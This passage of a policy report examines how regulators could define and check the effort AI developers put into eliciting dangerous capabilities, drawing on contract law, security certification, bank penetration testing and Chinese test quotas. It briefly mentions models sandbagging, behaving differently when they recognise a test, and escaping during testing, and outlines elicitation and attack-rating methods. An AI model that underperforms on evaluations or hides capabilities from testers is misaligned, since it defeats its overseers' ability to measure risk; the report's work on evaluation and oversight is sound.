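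Developers have several reasons not to write vague frameworks. Outside studies score such frameworks badly, and a company may want to show customers and future employees that it takes safety seriously. Companies that have signed the EU's Code have also committed to state-of-the-art elicitation, regardless of what they publish in California. California's low minimum therefore matters most for developers that haven't signed the Code and for models that nobody offers in the EU.

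SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they are following their frameworks. The penalty clause, which Kodama and Chen quote, sets a maximum of $1 million both for such statements and for breaking a framework. The prohibition does not apply to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances.

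In the earlier example, a company has a danger threshold of 40%, and its model scores 30% in the official test and 45% with the company's own scaffold. A vague framework might allow the company to leave the scaffold out of the test. If the company then announced that the model was below its danger threshold, the statement would probably be misleading, because the company knew about the 45% score.

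If the company had never built the scaffold, the same announcement might have been honest and reasonable. The rule therefore does much more to stop a company from hiding a result than to make it look for one. It could also discourage a company from trying stronger methods shortly before a release, since an alarming result would limit what the company could say.

A company can reduce this problem by describing its test honestly. "The model scored 30% with ten attempts and our standard scaffold" remains true if someone later reaches 45%, but "the model cannot carry out serious attacks" may turn out to be false. The rule on misleading statements gives companies a reason to prefer the first kind of statement, which is also more useful to anyone judging the result.

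### The federal position

Congress had passed no law on frontier models by June 2026, when CSIS's review ends. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light federal law that would override state AI laws. If such a law replaced SB 53 and RAISE without an equivalent duty, companies would no longer face state penalties for breaking their elicitation promises.

The federal government has relied on voluntary access instead. An executive order of June 2026 set up a framework under which companies can give the government access to models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, has agreements for pre-release testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. CSIS does not mention a required level of elicitation in its description of either arrangement. Government evaluators can try harder than the developer did to elicit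 a model's capabilities, but these arrangements do not oblige the developer to match that effort.

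## How contract law and security testing rules define effort

Courts and regulators defined effort long before anyone tested AI models. Judges in contract cases compare a company's conduct with that of others, and the Common Criteria for security products score an attacker's effort in points. EU rules for banks require a supervised attack lasting at least twelve weeks, while a Chinese standard sets the number of test questions. A law on elicitation could borrow from each approach, but lawmakers could not copy any of them unchanged.

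### Best efforts in contract law

A company that can't guarantee a result may promise its "best efforts", or in Britain its "best endeavours". Courts enforce this promise, even though the phrase sounds vague.

According to Mondaq's *Best efforts and endeavours*, the leading American case arose from the brewer Falstaff's purchase of the Ballantine beer brands in 1972. Falstaff agreed to pay $4 million plus 50 cents a barrel for six years, and promised its best efforts to "maintain a high volume of sales". A businessman who took control of Falstaff in 1975 cut Ballantine's advertising from $1 million a year to $115,000 and closed the depot that served small shops and bars around New York. Falstaff became profitable again, but by 1976 Ballantine's sales were 46% below their 1974 level, compared with a 13% fall for all brewers outside the top 15.

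In *Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing Corporation*, Judge Friendly (1979) held that Falstaff had broken its promise of sales volume for Ballantine. He compared Ballantine's sales with those of rival brewers, and Falstaff's treatment of Ballantine with its treatment of its own brands. Falstaff had to treat Ballantine at least as well as its own brands, but equal treatment was not enough, because Falstaff was free to let its own brands shrink if that raised profits. Falstaff did not have to bankrupt itself to keep the promise.

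The seller's trustee only had to show that Falstaff did not care about Ballantine's sales volume, not which steps would have saved the sales. Falstaff then had to prove that any significant step it could have taken would have been financially disastrous.

In the English case, Blackpool Airport signed a 15-year agreement in 2005 to use its best endeavours to promote the low-cost services of the airline Jet2, and for four years it let Jet2 fly outside normal hours, according to Fenwick Elliott's *Jet2.com Ltd v Blackpool Airport Ltd* (2012). After a dispute over those flights, the Court of Appeal held by a majority that the airport had to stay open for them. The court reasoned that early and late flights were essential to Jet2's business model, according to HSF Kramer's *Court of Appeal decision on best endeavours clause* (2012). The airport's losses did not excuse it from this obligation,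 although Leasing Life reports that it would not have had to keep subsidising a service that could never make money.

According to Building Law Monthly's *Best endeavours*, the court also explained that judges will usually enforce such a promise unless its goal is too vague or the parties have given no criteria for assessing the effort. A promise can bind even if its exact limits are hard to define in advance.

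The shift in the burden of proof would work well for elicitation. If an official showed that a developer stopped testing while scores were still rising, the developer would have to show that it had no significant and affordable step left. The official would not need to know which scaffold the developer should have built. Friendly's comparison with Falstaff's own brands would also work for elicitation. The EU drafters tried something similar with their abandoned 75% target, but Friendly did not need a percentage.

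The main difficulty is that a low test score, unlike falling sales, is not a visible sign of neglect, because it can come from either a weak test or a weak model. The seller of Ballantine could also track how many barrels were sold and sue for lost royalties. The people whom a dangerous model might harm normally never see the test records, so an official would have to look for neglect on their behalf.

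### Attack points under the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are international rules for certifying the security of products such as smartcards. A laboratory tests each product against its "security target", which lists the security requirements the product is claimed to meet. The EU scheme in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) makes the Common Criteria's testing method binding and bars companies from certifying their own products.

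A certificate states one of five levels of vulnerability testing, and the level sets how strong an attacker the laboratory must imitate. That strength is "Basic" at levels 1 and 2, "Enhanced-Basic" at level 3, "Moderate" at level 4 and "High" at level 5. The level also sets how widely the laboratory must search for known weaknesses. Security mailing lists and bulletins are enough at levels 1 and 2, but from level 3 the search includes conference papers and university theses.

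The laboratory adds up points for five factors to decide how strong an attacker must be to carry out a particular attack. The point values come from the testing manual, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022).

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for two weeks, 4 for a month, 7 for two months, 10 for three, 13 for four, 15 for five, 17 for six, 19 for longer |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
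| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information, 3 for restricted, 7 for sensitive, 11 for critical |
| Access to the product | 0 for unlimited access, 1 if the attack needs less than a day, 4 if less than a month, 10 if a month or more |
| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for bespoke, 9 for several bespoke kinds |

Suppose an expert (6 points) takes three weeks (4) to break into a payment terminal. The expert uses a design document that the maker shares only under a confidentiality agreement (3), two weeks with the device (4) and specialised measuring tools (4). The attack scores 21 points in total.

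Totals up to 9 count as Basic, 10 to 13 as Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 as Moderate, 20 to 24 as High, and anything above 24 as beyond High. This attack would therefore require a High attacker. The terminal could still get a level 4 certificate, which requires it to resist Moderate attackers, but it would fail level 5. If standard equipment turned out to be enough, the total would drop to 17 and the terminal would fail level 4 too.

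The level also limits the laboratory's work. According to the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), evaluators need not test for weaknesses that only a stronger attacker could exploit. The Code sets no such limit, because it directs signatories to match misuse actors without specifying how strong those actors are.

According to the manual, its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a given technology. A separate document covers how to apply the points to smartcards, and a 2025 amendment on EUR-Lex provides for updating that document.

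Two other features of the EU scheme would be useful for elicitation. The first is the "state-of-the-art document", a specific text that sets out testing methods. The European Commission lists the binding ones in an annex, and a testing body that wants to depart from one must justify this to a national authority and wait for its approval. The scheme therefore already has the kind of official list that The Future Society proposed for AI. The second is the "protection profile", which sets security requirements for a category of products. A similar document for AI could name the attackers that every hacking evaluation must consider, instead of leaving the choice to each signatory. It would have to be compulsory, because an applicant under the EU scheme can usually write its own security target instead of using a protection profile.

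The scheme's certificates would fit AI models badly. They can last up to five years, and the seller must ensure that the products it sells are "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory tested. Developers change their models far more often than every five years.

### Supervised attacks on banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires selected banks and other financial companies to undergo "threat-led penetration testing", in which testers attack their live systems as a real intruder would. The companies must do this at least every three years unless the responsible authority changes the interval (Springlex, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT*, 2022).

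The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out how to test a bank's security. An outside intelligence firm studies who might attack the bank and proposes scenarios. The bank picks at least three, at most one of which may be speculative. The testers then attack for at least 12 weeks. The bank's security staff are not told about the test, because they would be more alert if they knew. Evaluators of AI models similarly worry that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

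A team of external testers needs a manager with five years' experience and at least two other members with two years each. Together they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments. In exceptional circumstances, a bank may hire a less qualified team if it mitigates the resulting risks. It may use its own staff if the authority agrees, but it must hire external testers for every third test.

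Three people working full-time for 12 weeks would work 36 person-weeks, although the regulation does not set their hours. The European standard EN 17640, for shorter tests of security products, is more detailed. iTeh's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) describes defined skill levels and a work estimate for each task. The Code's example of 20 business days includes no team size or task-by-task estimate.

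The supervision is probably more valuable than the 12-week minimum. The authority assigns a manager and at least one alternate to each test. It approves the scope, the intelligence report and the attack plan, and can reject the testers before the bank hires them. The testers report their progress every week, and the attack phase ends only when the bank's control team, the intelligence firm, the testers and the authority's managers agree. The bank can suspend a test that threatens serious damage, but it can't use good early results as a reason to end one. A similar rule for AI would address the developer's incentive to stop testing while the score is low.

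Testers who get stuck can receive a "leg-up", such as a login that lets them continue from the next stage. Evaluators could do the same for a model. If it fails at the first of ten steps in a network attack, they could complete that step for it and test the other nine. If the model then finishes the attack, it lacks only the skill needed for the first step, which they couldn't tell from a score of zero. The evaluators would have to report the help, since an assisted success does not show that the model can carry out the whole attack.

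The timetable would not work for AI models. A bank has up to six months to define the scope, intelligence gathering takes about four weeks, the attack takes at least 12 and the joint review afterwards can take another ten. The whole process can therefore take about a year, while the Code requires a new full assessment of many models every six months. A minimum number of weeks also does little to define the effort in automated testing, because an AI agent could make ten attempts in 12 weeks or a hundred thousand. The authority also needs skilled staff for every test, so the AI Office would need people who understand elicitation well enough to challenge a developer's plan.

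### China's test quotas

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a Chinese national standard for generative AI services, sets a fixed amount of testing. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The tests assess the content a service generates, not whether the model has dangerous capabilities. The standard's 31 categories of risk include incitement to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination, copyright infringement and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

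| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum random sample | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the service's answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The main bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, and the provider can distribute the rest as it likes. The provider must update the banks at least once a month.

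Anyone with the records can check these numbers, unlike "state of the art". But the quotas largely leave it to the provider to decide how hard the questions are. A blunt request for illegal material and a disguised one both count as one question, although the disguised one is much more likely to get a bad answer.

The overall pass rate can also hide failures in particular categories. A random sample of 1,000 questions from a bank of the minimum size would include about ten of the 20 questions on a smaller risk. A service could answer every sampled question on nine such risks badly and still pass, because it would fail about 90 questions and the standard allows 100 failures.

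A 90% pass rate is also the wrong kind of target for dangerous capabilities. It may be tolerable for offensive remarks, but a model that gave working help with a biological weapon in one answer out of ten would be extremely dangerous. The Chinese test measures how often a service behaves badly on a sample of questions, while a capability test measures the most a model can do under any reasonable method. More refusals improve a service's result on the Chinese test but make the result of a capability test less informative.

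The pairing of the two refusal tests is worth copying, because a service that refused everything would pass the first but fail the second. That service would have passed xAI's test of restricted questions. Evaluators could similarly include tasks that a model is known to solve in a test of dangerous capabilities. If the model failed those tasks, the set-up would probably be faulty or the model might be sandbagging. Updating hacking exercises monthly would also help, since published solutions can end up in a model's training data.

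The quotas' practical effect is uncertain. The State Administration for Market Regulation classifies the standard as recommended, and CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) expresses doubt about how far Chinese companies will follow such guidelines as they rush to develop new models. However, the standard is meant to support registering services with the authorities, which may give companies a stronger reason to comply.

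### A points scale for elicitation

The Common Criteria scale comes closest of the four approaches to what the Code needs, because it turns a description of an attacker into a limit on the tester's work. A rough version for elicitation could keep the scale's points and classes but change what they stand for.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time spent on prompts, scaffolds and training | As in the Common Criteria |
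| Expertise | 0 for an ordinary user, 3 for a competent programmer, 6 for an expert in elicitation, 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the model | 0 for public documents, 3 for information under a confidentiality agreement, 7 for internal reports, 11 for closely guarded training methods |
| Access to the model | 0 for downloadable weights, 1 for an ordinary account, 4 for a fine-tuning service or many accounts, 10 for stolen weights |
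| Computing | 0 for up to $1,000, 4 for up to $100,000, 7 for up to $10 million, 9 for more |

The model's rating is the fewest points needed for an elicitation method that brings its score to or above the danger threshold. The model passes for a given class of attacker if its rating is higher than the most points that class can have. A Moderate attacker, for example, can have at most 19 points, so the model needs a rating of at least 20 to pass. The evaluator would only have to try methods that need 19 points or fewer.

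Palisade's hacking contest shows how this would work. Among the agents that solved 19 of the 20 exercises, one took 17 hours to build and another took about 500. If an expert built each agent (6 points) using an ordinary account (1) and less than $1,000 of computing (0), each scores 7 points before time is counted. The first took about two working days, which adds 1 point, for a total of 8. The second would have taken one person about three months, which adds 10, for a total of 17. If solving 19 exercises is the danger threshold, *R* is at most 8, and even a Basic attacker could reach the threshold.

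An evaluator who knew only the 500-hour agent would have put *R* at 17 and passed the model as resistant to Enhanced-Basic attackers, making it look safer than it was. Nobody knows for certain which method takes the least effort, so the measured *R* is only an upper limit on the true one. The scale therefore does not solve the problem of under-elicitation.

The $36 attack by Wei and colleagues shows how quickly a rating can change. A programmer (3 points) with a free model and a rented chip could repeat it in a day, for a total of 3 points. If experts (6) had needed three months (10) to develop the method, their attack would have rated 16. Publishing the method would then have lowered the rating from 16 to 3 without any change to the model.

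Published attacks have the same effect on security products. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security asks for a new search of public vulnerability databases if the last one is 30 days old or more. Evaluators could adopt that rule for elicitation, but they would have to search papers, blog posts and code collections instead of an organised database.

The points are also a poor measure of a test's quality. OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss more dangerous would score at least 15 points, 8 for experts in several fields and 7 for computing, before counting any time. Yet it barely improved the model's hacking, and a badly run test could score just as high. Evaluators can use the scale to specify which attacker to imitate, but not to show that they did it well.

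Near a limit, a small difference can change the rating. If we assume expert staff, an ordinary account and the third band for computing, the Code's €1 million attacker would score 24 (High) with three months' work and 27 (beyond High) with four. Beyond High, the scale sets no upper limit on the tester's work. The expertise factor ignores the number of people, so ten experts in one field get the same 6 points as one. That omission matters more for elicitation than for many attacks on a single device, because ten people can try ten scaffolds at once.

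### Why the security scale is more reliable

The Common Criteria points are based on decades of recorded attacks, and the rules change slowly. The 2022 edition was the first major revision since 2017, according to Common Criteria (2022). An elicitation scale would go out of date much sooner. One written in the summer of 2025 could reasonably have given little weight to large token budgets in hacking tests, and would have been wrong by the end of that year. The computing bands would also need regular updating as prices fall.

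A security laboratory also has a specification to test against. The Common Criteria manual gives the example of a terminal that users unlock with a code of four to six digits. The rules forbid repeated digits and simple sequences, which leaves 5,026 possible four-digit codes. A lock after repeated errors limits an attacker to 60 guesses an hour, so finding a four-digit code takes an average of 5,026 ÷ 2 ÷ 60, or about 42 hours. The manual scores this attack at one point, for the time it takes. The terminal fails at every level, and would still fail if points were added for access.

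The laboratory can calculate this from the design without making any guesses. An evaluator can't do the same for a model's abilities, because the developer did not design them one by one and has no list of them. The evaluator also can't count the possible prompts and scaffolds to calculate how long an attacker would need to find a good one, and so has to rely mostly on failed attempts.

A detailed risk scenario could partly replace the missing specification. For example, an evaluator can check whether a model has taken control of a simulated company network, much as a security laboratory can check whether an attacker has read a protected file. The scale would therefore work much better for hacking than for manipulation, where success is harder to check.

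For now, the AI Office could use such a scale to make developers describe their assumed attackers in the same terms. A developer that claimed to have matched a Moderate attacker would have to state the time, expertise, access and computing it had assumed, and an official could compare those figures with the test. Passing or failing a model on its total score would be premature. The EU's own security scheme sets a similar limit, normally allowing certificates at its two highest levels only for products that already have an agreed testing method.

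## Checking whether enough effort was made

Evaluators usually discover under-elicitation only when another team tests the same model harder and gets a higher score. If the second team gets the same score, both teams may have reached the model's limit, or both may have missed the same method. Proving that a test fell short is therefore much easier than proving that it was good enough.

An official at the AI Office will rarely have a second score to compare, and usually has to start from what the developer wrote down.

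### What a Model Report can prove

The Code's full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to give the AI Office a Model Report with all relevant test results. Signatories must describe in it how they ran and scored the tests, how they elicited the model, and what access and resources the evaluators had. They must also compare the risk with mitigations in place to the risk with the model "fully elicited".

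The signatory must also explain how scores compare "across the evaluation settings". So a developer that tested its model at 2.5 million tokens and again at 50 million can't report only the lower score.

Officials can use these records to spot omissions, such as a team making one attempt per task or never dealing with refusals, and ask the team why. But the records can't show that a method nobody tried would have failed.

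The Code doesn't specify how much detail a developer must give about elicitation, so a developer might write only that it used scaffolding and prompt engineering. To judge the test, an official would need to know at least the model version, the tools, the token limit, the number of attempts, how the team handled refusals and crashed runs, and why it stopped.

Signatories must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a software fault ruined 20% of the attempts, five samples would have a 67% chance of including a ruined one. If the fault ruined only 5%, the chance would be 23%, and it would take 59 samples to raise it to 95%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should whenever a score is close to a danger threshold.

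The signatory draws the samples itself, so it can easily manipulate them. If 20% of attempts were ruined, a dishonest developer could redraw the five samples until all of them looked clean, which would take about three draws on average. The Office could make this harder by asking for a numbered list of all attempts and choosing the samples from it.

Timing is another weakness. The AI Office normally gets the Model Report by the day of release, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the Office believes a signatory is acting in good faith, it may send an interim report first and the full report up to 15 business days late. The interim report must justify the decision to proceed but need not describe the elicitation. Customers could therefore use a model for three weeks before any official can read how the developer tested it.

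Under Measure 10.1, signatories must also keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after release, along with a record of key decisions and the reasons for choosing a particular method. They need not keep the decisions and reasons in one place and may compile them when the Office asks. This saves paperwork but makes it easier to invent a good reason afterwards. A dated test plan would be better evidence. If the plan specified fifty attempts per task and the team made twelve, the developer would have to explain what changed.

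### Choices that look like measurements

Some decisions about a test are hard to spot even in a detailed record. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers make value judgements about what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose them as judgements. In its report on GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI counted it as a success when the model refused a task in a capability test.

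Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 tasks, fails 50 and refuses 30. Its score is 20% if refusals count as failures, 29% if they are left out, and 50% if they count as successes. Counting refusals as successes, as OpenAI does, is the most cautious choice, and it removes a developer's reason to leave refusals in the test, since each one raises the score. It doesn't correct for a poor scaffold, because the 50 failures still count as failures. An official would also learn little from the score of a model that refuses nearly everything.

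Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points at which developers make such choices. Developers would have to state their decision at each point and the principle behind it, but could decide as they wished. For elicitation, the list could include how refusals are treated and when a test ends. The Office could then see, for example, that one developer always stops after ten attempts while its competitors continue to fifty. A standard form would stop developers from leaving the question out, though it would not detect a false answer.

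### What the public can see

Outside researchers are often best placed to notice a weak method, but they don't normally see Model Reports. In its November 2025 comparison of eight developers, the Future of Life Institute found elicitation methods for only three.

| Technique | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attempts, tokens or time | Hacking, weapons and alignment tests | Hacking and AI self-improvement tests | Hacking, deception and machine-learning tests |
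| Scaffolding | Hacking tests | Used, but tests not specified | Hacking, deception and machine-learning tests |
| Tools | Hacking and weapons tests | Hacking tests | Hacking tests |
| Prompting | Weapons tests, with prompts revised after studying failures | Used, but tests not specified | Hacking and weapons tests |
| Extra training or a helpful-only version | Weapons tests | Used, but tests not specified | Not listed |

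The comparison covers only disclosure, so it doesn't distinguish a developer that did no elicitation from one that did it without disclosing it. It also predates the AI Office's enforcement powers. Still, xAI's entry was as empty as Meta's, even though xAI had signed the Code and Meta had not.

The Code does little to fill this gap. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summaries must give a "high-level" account of results and need not mention elicitation. There are good reasons to keep an effective hacking scaffold secret, but those reasons don't apply to the number of attempts or the token limit.

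Published benchmark scores are a poor substitute, because a report could contain excellent benchmark records without testing some of the capabilities that the Code lists. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to sort 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks by the Code's list of capabilities and tendencies. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned its reliability. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own. The study left out coding benchmarks and developers' private tests, so these abilities may be tested elsewhere.

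### Repetition by outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate the model, in addition to running their own evaluations. The outsiders must understand the risk being evaluated, have experience in running evaluations and keep information secure. They must not depend on the signatory financially, operationally or through its management. The signatory may not store or analyse the outsiders' test runs without permission.

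A signatory can go without external evaluators if its model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable, for instance after a public call open for 20 business days. If the search failed, the signatory must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A developer could make a search fail by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. The Model Report must justify using either exception, so an official can ask to see the call and the replies.

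How much outside evaluators can learn from repeating a test depends on who chooses the method. If they run the same exercises with the developer's scaffold and get the same score, they confirm that the developer reported its result honestly, but they don't learn whether a better scaffold exists. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations that "confirm or provide additional evidence to claims". Such confirmation is useful, but to check elicitation, evaluators must be free to try for a higher score with methods they choose themselves.

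In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for which it had unusually good access. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up its Codex scaffold. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. Readers can't tell whether that approval changed anything.

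METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* dealt with this problem better. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, again with raw reasoning. METR stated that the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. Every outside evaluator could include a similar statement in its report.

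Evaluators can also examine a developer's documents without repeating its tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about a risk report by Anthropic, drew on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages missing from the report's public version. Such a review takes fewer resources than new tests and can find missing experiments or weak reasoning, but it relies on the company to answer honestly.

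Developers choose their own evaluators, who may hope to be invited back. The Code requires signatories to explain their choice of evaluators. It also lets them have the evaluators describe their access and resources directly to the AI Office, so an evaluator given only eight days for testing could say so without the developer editing the account. Such direct reporting should be compulsory, because a developer that gave its evaluators too little time will not choose it.

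### Assessors who work inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

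Embedded assessors could discover that a company has a better scaffold than the one it used in its official test, which most other checks would miss. An evaluator with only API access can't know that the scaffold exists. Someone who can read the company's code and internal discussions might find it, and might also notice that the team stopped testing just after a reassuring result. Six people can't follow everything in a large company, so finding nothing would be only moderate evidence of good elicitation.

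Companies grant this access voluntarily and can withdraw it. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic withheld pre-release access to Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute only days before Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators. Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith, but outsiders should not have to rely on that. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories, an arrangement that a company could not end on its own.

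A company's own engineers already know how much effort went into its tests. The Code lists protecting staff who report systemic risks to the authorities as one sign of a healthy risk culture, and Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool. An engineer who saw a manager end a test early could report it without anyone having to prove the point by getting a better score from the model. Few officials could learn this any other way, but the engineer would have to be willing to risk their career.

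### What the AI Office can do, and what it has done

The AI Office can also test a model itself, but must consult the AI Board first. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows such testing to check compliance if the information the Office has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. Before requesting access, the Office may use a "structured dialogue" to question the developer about its internal testing.

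The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what access the Commission can demand. It has applied since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand access to everything the developer's employees can reach, including the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. With the weights, its evaluators could fine-tune the model and so try harder than the developer did to elicit its capabilities. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the developer can't study the tests.

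The Commission may also specify a minimum speed, which is important for long runs. UK AISI's 355 hacking runs would use 17.75 billion tokens if each reached the 50-million-token limit. They would take 205 days over a connection that handled 1,000 tokens a second, but two days at 100,000 tokens a second.

Skilled evaluators may be harder to get than access to models. The European Commission can appoint outside experts, including members of its scientific panel, which it says has 60 members. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, which is sensible because many of the people best at elicitation have worked with the companies. The Code's drafters wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and urged it to recruit as aggressively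 as the British institute does.

Besides fining a developer for weak testing, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 of the Act for refusing access to a model or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information, according to ComplianceHub.wiki. Proving that a developer misstated its number of attempts is far easier than proving that its elicitation fell short of the state of the art. The Office should therefore put its main questions about elicitation in a formal request, so that the Commission can fine a developer for a false answer.

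So far the Office has mostly asked questions. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice, with formal powers for use if needed. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests in August 2026, to only some developers of the most advanced models, because it had already been in close contact with others. Among other things, the Commission asked how much access developers gave outside evaluators and what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations.

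KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman warned in September that the Commission could restrict or even recall models. By October the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic had become linked to the summer's hacking incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews story, reports that the Office found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, which isn't settled. The answer matters for elicitation too, since the strongest tests often use unreleased models.

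Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission then asked both companies for more details, including how they had changed their risk assessments. In an open letter described in the same newsletter, The Future Society and other groups object that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They urge the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results, and to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. This suggests the Commission had not yet taken those steps by late November. None of the reported questions is directly about how hard a developer tried to elicit its model's capabilities.

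### Rewards for beating the score

A regulator could also pay outsiders to find what the developer missed. Palisade's hacking contest offered only small prizes, but it attracted agents that beat the one Palisade had used to set the difficulty. If a developer reports a score of 40%, for example, the AI Office could offer €50,000 to anyone who gets 50% from the same model with the same computing budget. If someone succeeds by using a better method, the elicitation gap was at least 10 points.

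If nobody succeeds in an elicitation contest, the strength of that evidence depends on how strong the competition was. A €500 prize would attract few experts. A developer that ran its own contest could keep the prize small or forbid fine-tuning, so a regulator or an industry fund would be a better organiser. The organiser should publish how many teams entered, what access they had and how close they came.

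An entrant can also win by luck. Suppose the test has 100 exercises and the model has a 40% chance of solving each, whatever scaffold the entrants use. Each entrant then has about a 2.7% chance of solving at least 50. With 50 entrants, there is about a 75% chance that somebody wins without finding a better method. The organiser should therefore run the winning method again on exercises the entrants have not seen. This would also expose a scaffold tailored to the published exercises.

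Open contests are better suited to testing a model's hacking skills than its knowledge of biology. Nobody should invite the public to draw out a model's knowledge of pathogens, so a contest to do that would have to be limited to vetted teams, and their failure to draw it out would prove less. Even in a hacking contest, the organiser would need to decide whether to publish the winning method, because attackers could use it too.

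### Reading a score curve

A developer can give some evidence that it made enough effort by reporting scores at several budgets instead of one. The two models in this table are invented.

| Tokens per attempt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | 20% |
| 10 million | 31% | 40% |
| 100 million | 42% | 42% |

Model A gained 11 points from each of the last two tenfold increases, while Model B gained only two from the last one. Model A's curve has not levelled off, so 42% is not a good estimate of its limit. A report that gave only the last row would make the models look equal.

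Model A's scores fit the formula *S* = 20 + 11 × log₁₀(*B*), where *B* is the budget in millions of tokens. If the danger threshold is 50% and the trend continues, the model will cross it at about 533 million tokens. At an assumed price of €1 per million tokens, one attempt of that length would cost about €533, which an attacker with the €1 million described in the Code could afford. The developer should test at a higher budget or treat the model as having crossed the threshold. If the threshold were 30%, the model would already have crossed it at 10 million tokens, and further testing would not change the decision.

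Developers could make a rising curve look flat by choosing budgets that are close together. Model A's score, for example, rises by only about one point between 80 and 100 million tokens. A rule should therefore require each budget to be ten times the previous one, or at least fix the ratio between budgets.

In a small test, results can also look flat by chance. With 100 independent attempts at each budget, the 95% margin of error on Model A's 11-point rise is about 13 points, and the measured rise has a 9% chance of falling below two points. A developer that ran the test several times could report only the flattest result. Running the same exercises at every budget reduces the error, and requiring every run to be reported prevents the developer from choosing among them.

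The most serious weakness is that a bad scaffold also produces a flat curve, for example if it loses the model's notes after 5 million tokens. An official therefore needs both the curve and an outsider who has tried a different approach.

### When a better method appears later

A higher score obtained later does not by itself prove that the first test was inadequate. Suppose a developer tests a model in March and reports a score of 30%, and in June a researcher publishes a new scaffold that raises the same model's score to 52%. The developer could not have used a scaffold that did not yet exist. The same 52% would be strong evidence of a poor test if the researcher had published the scaffold in January, or if the developer had been using something similar in its own products for a year.

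A choice such as a low token cap in hacking tests can go from defensible to careless within a year. Officials therefore need to know when a better method became available, when the developer learned of it and when testing finished.

ComplianceHub.wiki notes that Article 101 allows fines only for intentional or negligent conduct, and negligence depends on what a careful developer would have known at the time. The June scaffold therefore would not justify a fine for the March test. It could still require the developer to update its Model Report and retest, and a developer that ignored it could be at fault from then on.

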